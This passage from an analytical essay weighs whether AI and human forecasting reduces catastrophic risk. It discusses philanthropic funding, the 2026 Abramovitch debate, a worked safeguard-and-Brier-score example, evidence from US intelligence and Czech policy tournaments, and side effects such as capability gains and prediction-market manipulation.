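| Future of Life Foundation's fellowship | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | Part of a wider interest in reasoning and coordination |
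| EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start; grants usually below $150,000 | A supporting field for AI safety and governance |

The new fund can't replace what Coefficient Giving had planned, since it starts with about a tenth as much money, which has to cover all its subjects. But it could suit early experiments. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and many large funders don't make grants that small. EA Funds has promised a first report on the fund's grants before the end of 2026.

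### What the calls kept from 2021 and what they changed

Coefficient Giving kept the central argument of Hendrycks and colleagues, that better forecasts and advice would prevent some catastrophic mistakes. Its request also includes versions of both tools proposed in 2021. It describes the forecaster in almost the same way and divides the adviser's work among scenario planning, question decomposition and argument analysis.

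The source of the danger changed more. The 2021 proposal mainly addressed conflict between countries, but by 2026 Coefficient Giving was most concerned with decisions about AI itself, such as how to deploy and regulate it. Its intended users therefore included scientists and executives at AI and biotechnology companies as well as government officials. These people may be easier to reach than a president in a nuclear crisis, and they make some of their decisions repeatedly, which gives researchers more chances to learn whether the advice helped.

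The later programs also treat AI as a possible cause of bad judgment, and not only because leaders might rely on it too much. By 2026 many people were already using general-purpose models to make decisions. Tests for sycophancy and framing address this use, and would be useful even if no government ever adopted an AI forecaster.

Hendrycks and colleagues had called their approach speculative and given it middling ratings, whereas the Future of Life Foundation thought its fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk". In the years between, the evidence that AI can forecast accurately had become much stronger, but the evidence that its forecasts improve decisions had strengthened less. Coefficient Giving's request cites several studies of forecasting accuracy and none in which an AI forecast improved a high-stakes decision.

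## Does better forecasting reduce catastrophic risk?

In late April 2026, two months after Coefficient Giving announced the end of its Forecasting Fund, Marcus Abramovitch called on the effective altruism movement to stop funding forecasting. Abramovitch had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and would have gained status if forecasting were useful. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* compares forecasting to blockchain, since enthusiasts of both look for problems to solve with their tool. Abramovitch estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, but could find hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. Other grants, by contrast, had freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages and saved about 200,000 people from malaria.

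Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute, who declared an obvious interest in the outcome, shared many of Abramovitch's concerns but replied that forecasts had already influenced some very important decisions, mostly in work the institute can't describe publicly. *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately*, another reply, agrees that spending tens of millions of dollars more would probably bring a poor return, but argues that the early grants to Metaculus and Manifold have paid off many times over. It puts Coefficient Giving's total spending at about $50 million over almost a decade, which is compatible with Abramovitch's figure because his also counts other donors and investors.

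Most of the dispute was about human forecasters and prediction markets, but AI forecasters would have to reduce catastrophic risk in the same way. Four things would have to be true:

1. Some catastrophes would happen because people misjudged a probability.
2. Better forecasts are available on the questions concerned.
3. The people making the decisions would act on them.
4. The side effects would not outweigh the gain.

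### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a laboratory can buy a safeguard that costs $2 million and would prevent an accident costing $100 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of an accident is above 2%. The laboratory thinks the chance is 1%, so it doesn't buy, and its expected loss is $1 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what it would gain from each of three forecasters. Each is well calibrated and gives forecasts that average 1%.

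| Forecasts | Improvement in expected Brier score | Gain per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% or 1.8%, equally often | 0.00006 | 0 |
| 8% a tenth of the time, about 0.22% otherwise | 0.00054 | 0.6 |
| 100% once in a hundred times, 0% otherwise | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

The first forecaster has real information, but the laboratory never buys the safeguard because even 1.8% is too low to justify it. When the second forecaster says 8%, the laboratory spends 2 to avoid an expected loss of 8, for a net saving of 6. The second forecaster says 8% a tenth of the time, so it is worth an average of 0.6 per decision. That is more than half of what a perfect forecaster would be worth, although the improvement in the Brier score is far too small to detect in any of the contests between AI and humans.

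If the laboratory heeds only 30% of the warnings, the second forecaster's value falls to 0.18. Getting the laboratory to heed 60% would raise the value to 0.36, which is more than any improvement in accuracy could achieve. Even a perfect forecaster would be worth only 0.29 if the laboratory still heeded 30% of the warnings.

The gain also depends on the 8% figure being right, which would be hard to check. Even if the laboratory ignored every warning, it would need 36 warnings without an accident to reject 8% at the usual 5% significance level, or about 360 decisions if one in ten produced a warning. If the laboratory bought the safeguard each time, it would never find out whether the warnings were right.

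### Mistakes about probability and other causes

Coefficient Giving expects people to make significant mistakes about AI because the technology is unprecedented, progress is disorienting, and many decisions will have to be quick. Disagreement among people who have studied the risk supports this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong. If a costly safeguard were worth having only when the risk was above 5%, one group would be seriously mistaken about whether to have it.

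But a laboratory can know the right probability and still not buy the safeguard. Suppose an accident costs 100, of which the laboratory would pay only 10 and other people would pay the rest. The laboratory would then buy the safeguard only if the risk were above 20%, so it could fully believe a warning of 8% and still not act on it. A better forecast would not solve this problem, but a law that made the laboratory pay for all the damage would.

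Competition has a similar effect. A company may think that if it slows down to be careful, a rival will cause the same accident. If the safeguard would prevent only a fifth of the expected damage, even a company that cared about all the damage wouldn't buy it unless the risk were above 10%.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that governments already have many policies that no expert who has considered them honestly supports, so it's unclear why one more expert would change them just because it is an AI. Forecasts could still help indirectly, since voters or legislators who believed the 8% might demand the law that made the laboratory pay. For that to happen, the forecast would have to reach them and not only the laboratory.

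Misjudged probabilities seem likely to contribute to some catastrophes, but nobody knows what share. Better forecasts would help most when the people in charge have underestimated the risk of a disaster that would also harm them. An accidental nuclear war fits this description better than a race between AI companies.

### Forecasts on the questions concerned

AI systems now forecast about as well as very skilled humans on questions that resolve within months. The evidence is much weaker for questions about catastrophes and the future of AI. Rosenberg says he was "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI's progress, and that it would help more to identify forecasters whom people should trust. The institute is trying to find them through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

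On LessWrong's copy of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, one commenter asked why superforecasters had been so much more wrong about the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad than a few close observers of AI. The commenter suspected that the superforecasters hired for this work did not understand AI in detail and had compared it with the wrong past cases. Others thought this was too harsh. Metaculus seems to choose Pros who expect faster progress, and a commenter who appeared to be one of them reported being wrong more often by expecting AI to advance too quickly. Another commenter pointed out that investors, who had enormous sums at stake, had not valued Nvidia or OpenAI especially highly before 2022 either.

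A forecaster who starts from the base rate and rarely moves far from it may get excellent Brier scores while resembling the forecaster who says 0.2% or 1.8%. The laboratory needs a forecaster who can tell when the usual comparison no longer applies. Several superforecasters failed to do this in their estimates about AI, and high scores on short-term questions don't show that AI forecasters would do better.

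Some participants thought forecasts were already accurate enough. An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has made several forecasting grants, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. This is a good argument against paying for small improvements on ordinary questions. It is weaker for rare disasters, where a rise from 1% to 3% is also two percentage points but triples the expected loss.

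Abramovitch thought asking three smart people would be more useful than consulting a crowd. Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, replied that this was itself a kind of forecasting, and that research had shown how to do it better. In Vivalt's data, pooling forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and other small adjustments cut the remainder by about 60%, leaving roughly 16% of the original error. Five forecasts were enough to get much of the benefit of pooling. But these were forecasts of research results, often by people who knew the subject. Another commenter doubted that technical questions on a public site would attract enough informed forecasters to get the same benefit.

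Prediction markets can also understate the risk of catastrophes, because a trader who correctly bets on nuclear war may not be able to spend the winnings. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon destroys a city, and a 25% chance that money becomes worthless if this happens. Traders who care only about money would push the price to about 3%. The error is small, but an AI forecaster that relies on market prices could reproduce it.

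### Whether governments used accurate forecasts

The experience of the US intelligence agencies suggests that leaders don't readily act on good forecasts. The agencies were well placed to use them, since they ran their own prediction market and IARPA paid for the tournaments that the Good Judgment Project won. But Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies made "negligible use" of either in their reporting, even though both had been shown to work. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes more than a dozen forecasting projects in US intelligence and reports that no tournaments were still active when it was written.

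Lawfare attributes many of these failures to the projects' supporters not explaining probabilities and their value well enough to officials, and to resistance from people who feared for their careers or for the standing of subject experts. Tetlock has suggested that the agencies lost interest because the tournaments exposed how inaccurate experienced professionals were.

A more charitable explanation is that officials weren't convinced the forecasts were better. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that the agencies' prediction market was significantly more accurate than their written reports. But five analysts had to infer probabilities from the reports after giving their own forecasts on the same questions, so their opinions may have influenced what they inferred. Mandel disputed the finding in *Too soon to tell* (2019). This doubt doesn't apply to the Good Judgment Project's experiments,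 though, and the agencies made little use of the project's methods either.

The British government has its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. Its results are not public, and Arc Digital wrote that it was probably too early to judge its impact.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Czech Republic, where the think tank Czech Priorities ran a forecasting tournament with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. Its report, *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)*, describes how 16 ministries, departments and other institutions helped write most of the 54 questions. On average, 72 people forecast each question, and the institutions received written reports with the forecasts and the reasons behind them. A handful of institutions acted on these reports. One case involved the redesign of debt relief, in a country where about 6% of people are behind on their debts. Other institutions said they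 had used the forecasts in policymaking, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of this.

If "a handful" means four or five, between a quarter and a third of the institutions acted, which is close to the 30% in the laboratory example. But that estimate may be optimistic, because Czech Priorities also found that only about a quarter of promising contacts complete the process.

An earlier Czech forecast is an example of success. Czech Priorities' *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* recounts that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely circulated estimates put the number of refugees who would reach Czechia that year in the tens of thousands. The think tank's forecasters expected far more. It used their forecasts to write two scenarios, with 300,000 and 500,000 refugees, and more than 430,000 came. It included the scenarios in a study on how to integrate the refugees, which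 several ministries used to plan housing, schools and employment support.

This is the best public case in the dispute, because the forecast was accurate, differed from what most people expected, and reached officials who had to make a decision. But the account is Czech Priorities' own, and it doesn't show how much worse the ministries' plans would have been without the forecast. The ministries also received the forecast as part of an analysis they could use. When institutions chose topics that were only generally useful to their work, they usually had too little reason to act on the results. CNAS (2017), a think tank, studied a State Department bureau's use of Good Judgment's tournaments and likewise recommended building forecasts into a decision-making framework.

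Companies seem to have the same problem. One participant in the 2026 dispute had sold forecasting software to more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks since 2006. By this seller's account, customers canceled because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Managers ignored accurate forecasts of delays and overspending when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The seller has an obvious reason to blame customers, but the account fits what happened in US intelligence.

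Better records would make this question easier to answer. Most past forecasting programs seem to have kept much better records of how accurate their forecasts were than of how they were used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a US crowd-forecasting program that would review how forecasts influenced decisions and what happened afterwards.

### How much rests on undisclosed work

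Rosenberg's most important claims are that the Forecasting Research Institute has informed AI companies' capability scaling policies, which set out the safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and that it has advised senior US national security officials. If the institute's forecasts led a company to adopt a safeguard it would otherwise have rejected, that would be almost exactly the benefit supporters of forecasting hope for. But Rosenberg can't share most of the details.

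The public evidence is less direct. The International AI Safety Report, Stanford's AI Index and reports by RAND cite the institute's research, and the institute has given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office. This shows that influential people have heard of the work, but an official can cite a forecast to support a decision already made, so citations don't show that the forecast changed anything.

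Forecasting influenced one funding decision that can be traced publicly. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to get near-perfect scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks turned out to have little bearing on their disagreements about AI's impact. According to Rosenberg, this partly inspired Coefficient Giving's request for better benchmarks, which cites the tournament. Any effect on catastrophic risk would depend on what the new benchmarks revealed and whether anyone acted on it.

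The Swift Centre, a forecasting company, earns most of its income from organizations that want help with their decisions, rather than from grants, a staff member told Abramovitch. It has worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by the company's executive director, lists workshops and small projects with teams at the Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the science and technology department. In the same post, the director complains that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question and too little time on whether it is the right question.

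Customers who pay for forecasts probably expect to use them, so paying customers are better evidence of demand than citations are. But clients can pay for advice and then ignore it. Without knowing which policy the minister's team was working on, outsiders can't check whether the forecasts improved it.

On a much smaller scale, a commenter on LessWrong described using prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. The plan tied specific actions to specific probabilities in advance, which few government programs appear to have done. Abramovitch found this interesting but didn't change position.

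Even if the confidential work had influenced AI companies, the influence might not have been good. One critic argued that the companies would have behaved the same way without it, and that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk could have made their policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That answers part of the objection, but both groups could still be wrong. In the institute's own study of biological risk, most participants misjudged by years when AI would match top virologists.

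Rosenberg has said that the institute shows its confidential case studies to its funders, so the funders may be confident for good reasons that nobody else can assess. Abramovitch offered to sign a nondisclosure agreement and reconsider. The public record contains a few modest uses of forecasts and no case in which a forecast prevented a catastrophe. Such a case would be hard to document even if it existed, because the catastrophe wouldn't have happened.

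### Whether AI would make forecasts easier to use

AI removes some of the obstacles. Alexander points out that hiring superforecasters takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so it makes news when an organization such as Google DeepMind uses them to assess the risks of a model. FutureSearch's answer took five minutes and cost $8. Alexander also thinks that people may find a precise probability more believable from a machine than from a person, and that a well-known AI forecaster could earn a reputation like Nate Silver's.

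But people may not consult expertise even when it is cheap. Alexander sees smart people who work on AI posting claims online that a quick check with a chatbot would have corrected. US intelligence agencies had forecasts for years but didn't use them much, and price doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Vivalt was more hopeful, partly because AI systems may use forecasts in their own work even where people don't.

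Automating forecasting could also remove a useful part of the process. When the Founders Pledge employee investigated a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed thought the forecasts themselves were close to a side effect. They valued writing good questions, bringing disagreements into the open and breaking an argument into parts. If they are right, officials who get a forecast from an AI in five minutes may miss most of the benefit. An AI that helped them argue through the question might be more valuable, even if its forecasts were no more accurate.

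### Side effects

Forecasting tools could make AI more capable in general, which is the capabilities externality that Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about. Coefficient Giving considered whether projects might do this by producing useful training data or by encouraging developers to compete on benchmarks. It judged that the benefits would probably outweigh this risk because the funding was modest, the projects would apply existing models rather than fundamentally improve them, and the tools might make AI more transparent and better calibrated. It also tried to keep the request from encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

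The point about money is convincing, since $8 to $10 million is tiny compared with what AI companies spend. The separation between applying models and improving them is less clear, because the best forecasting systems already work as agents that search the web, and training OpenForecaster on forecasts made it better calibrated on other subjects. But trading firms and AI companies have their own reasons to build these systems, so a small grant probably has little effect on the pace of progress.

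Forecasts can also help attackers. One LessWrong commenter described forecasting as a "general fuel" that anyone can use. Suppose a government attacks a neighbor only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 50%. It always guesses 40%, so it never attacks. A good forecaster then tells it that its chance is 70% in half of the cases and 10% in the other half, so it attacks half the time and usually wins. But a government that always guessed 60%, and so always attacked, would attack less often if a forecaster showed it which wars it would probably lose.

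Better forecasts prevent wars that start from overconfidence, but they can also encourage an attack by a government that uncertainty had deterred. A similar problem could arise if AI companies used forecasts to choose research that would put them ahead of a rival. Preventing accidents is a safer use, because nobody benefits from an accident and everyone involved can use the same warning.

Overconfident forecasts can cancel the gain even without an adversary. Imagine a second laboratory that correctly puts the risk of an accident at 3% and plans to buy the safeguard. An overconfident forecaster persuades it that the risk is only 1%, so it doesn't buy. It saves 2 but takes on an expected loss of 3, for a net loss of 1. If this happened in one decision out of five, the average loss would be 0.2 per decision, slightly more than the 0.18 the first laboratory gained from good forecasts. The experiments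 on AI advice give some reason to worry about this, since people often accept a confident answer without checking it.

Correct warnings can also lose credibility. If a forecaster correctly gives an accident an 8% chance, there will be no accident 92% of the time, and leaders may conclude that the forecaster is an alarmist. Abramovitch had a similar worry about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. He feared that if its predictions fail, people who warn about AI will look like the boy who cried wolf. Another commenter thought the damage would be smaller, because many readers had understood that the scenario wasn't a confident prediction of particular dates.

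Forecasts can change the events they predict. Rosenberg notes that forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have strongly affected people's careers. A forecast that it will arrive soon may bring more people into safety research, but may also make companies and governments hurry to build it first.

Prediction markets add a financial motive to interfere with events or with how they are reported. Participants in the LessWrong discussion mentioned death threats against a journalist whose accurate report of a missile attack cost some gamblers money, and an investigation into whether someone had tampered with an airport thermometer used to settle a bet. One participant worried that someone who wants an event to happen could bet heavily that it won't, which would act as a bounty for anyone willing to take the other side of the bet and cause the event. An AI forecaster can avoid this problem because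 it doesn't need a market to produce a probability, but an owner who bets on its forecasts has the same motive as any other gambler.

None of these side effects clearly outweighs the possible gain. They matter most where forecasts reach rivals or where leaders accept them uncritically. Both are likely in the international crises that the 2021 proposal was written for.

### What philanthropy adds to commercial forecasting

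Good forecasts can already make a lot of money. The founder of the start-up Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Founders whose systems lose money are less likely to talk about it, but these results help explain why investors don't need a charity to encourage them. Abramovitch saw the growth of commercial prediction markets as a reason to stop giving, and thought most of their questions were of little use to society.

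Trading rewards accuracy on questions that resolve soon and that other people are willing to bet on. The founder didn't expect to repeat the Kalshi profits, because the AI had already captured most of the easy gains and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. Nobody can make a comparable profit from knowing how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of an epidemic in 2040. Rosenberg argues that markets also handle rare events and the effects of policies badly, and discourage forecasters from explaining their reasoning. The institute therefore pays experts and forecasters directly.

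Companies may still build some of the missing tools. After FutureSearch read a draft of Alexander's article, it added forecasts of what an action would cause. Companies can easily offer such forecasts, but testing them is hard because nobody sees what would have happened without the action. Charitable money is better spent on independent tests than on another forecaster, because a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product fails on the most important questions.

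The harder problem is that those who could prevent a catastrophe may not want to pay for a warning. A laboratory that would bear only 10 of the 100 in damage wouldn't buy a safeguard if the forecast risk were 8%, so the forecaster who sometimes says 8% is worth nothing to it. It still wouldn't act if a charity gave it the forecast for free. The charity would do better to help a regulator or a legislature, which can consider all 100 of the damage and require the safeguard.

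That kind of work is slow and expensive. The seller of forecasting software said that getting into a US government agency requires former senior officials who can make introductions, followed by months of contracting that may come to nothing. An $8 million grant therefore buys less than it seems to. The seller thought funders had spent too much on accuracy and platforms, because the results were easy to measure, and too little on getting leaders to agree in advance how a forecast would change a decision. Abramovitch was unimpressed by this kind of argument and compared it to a start-up blaming its failure on poor marketing. People adopted chatbots quickly without much persuasion, but chatbots help their users immediately, whereas an official who acts on a forecast of disaster must often accept a definite loss now to avoid an uncertain one later.

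Whether the spending is worthwhile also depends on how donors treat very small probabilities. Abramovitch compares it with donations that save a child's life for about $5,000, a rate at which $10 million a year could save about 2,000 lives. Forecasting would match this if the same money bought a reduction of about one in 400,000 in the chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. A supporter can easily believe in an effect that small, but no study could detect it. Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small probability by a large number because people are so bad at estimating small probabilities.

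Researchers could at least measure how often people act on forecasts. Vivalt is planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions. The trial could replace the laboratory example's invented 30% with a measured figure for some ordinary decisions, though it wouldn't show whether a president would listen to an AI during a crisis.
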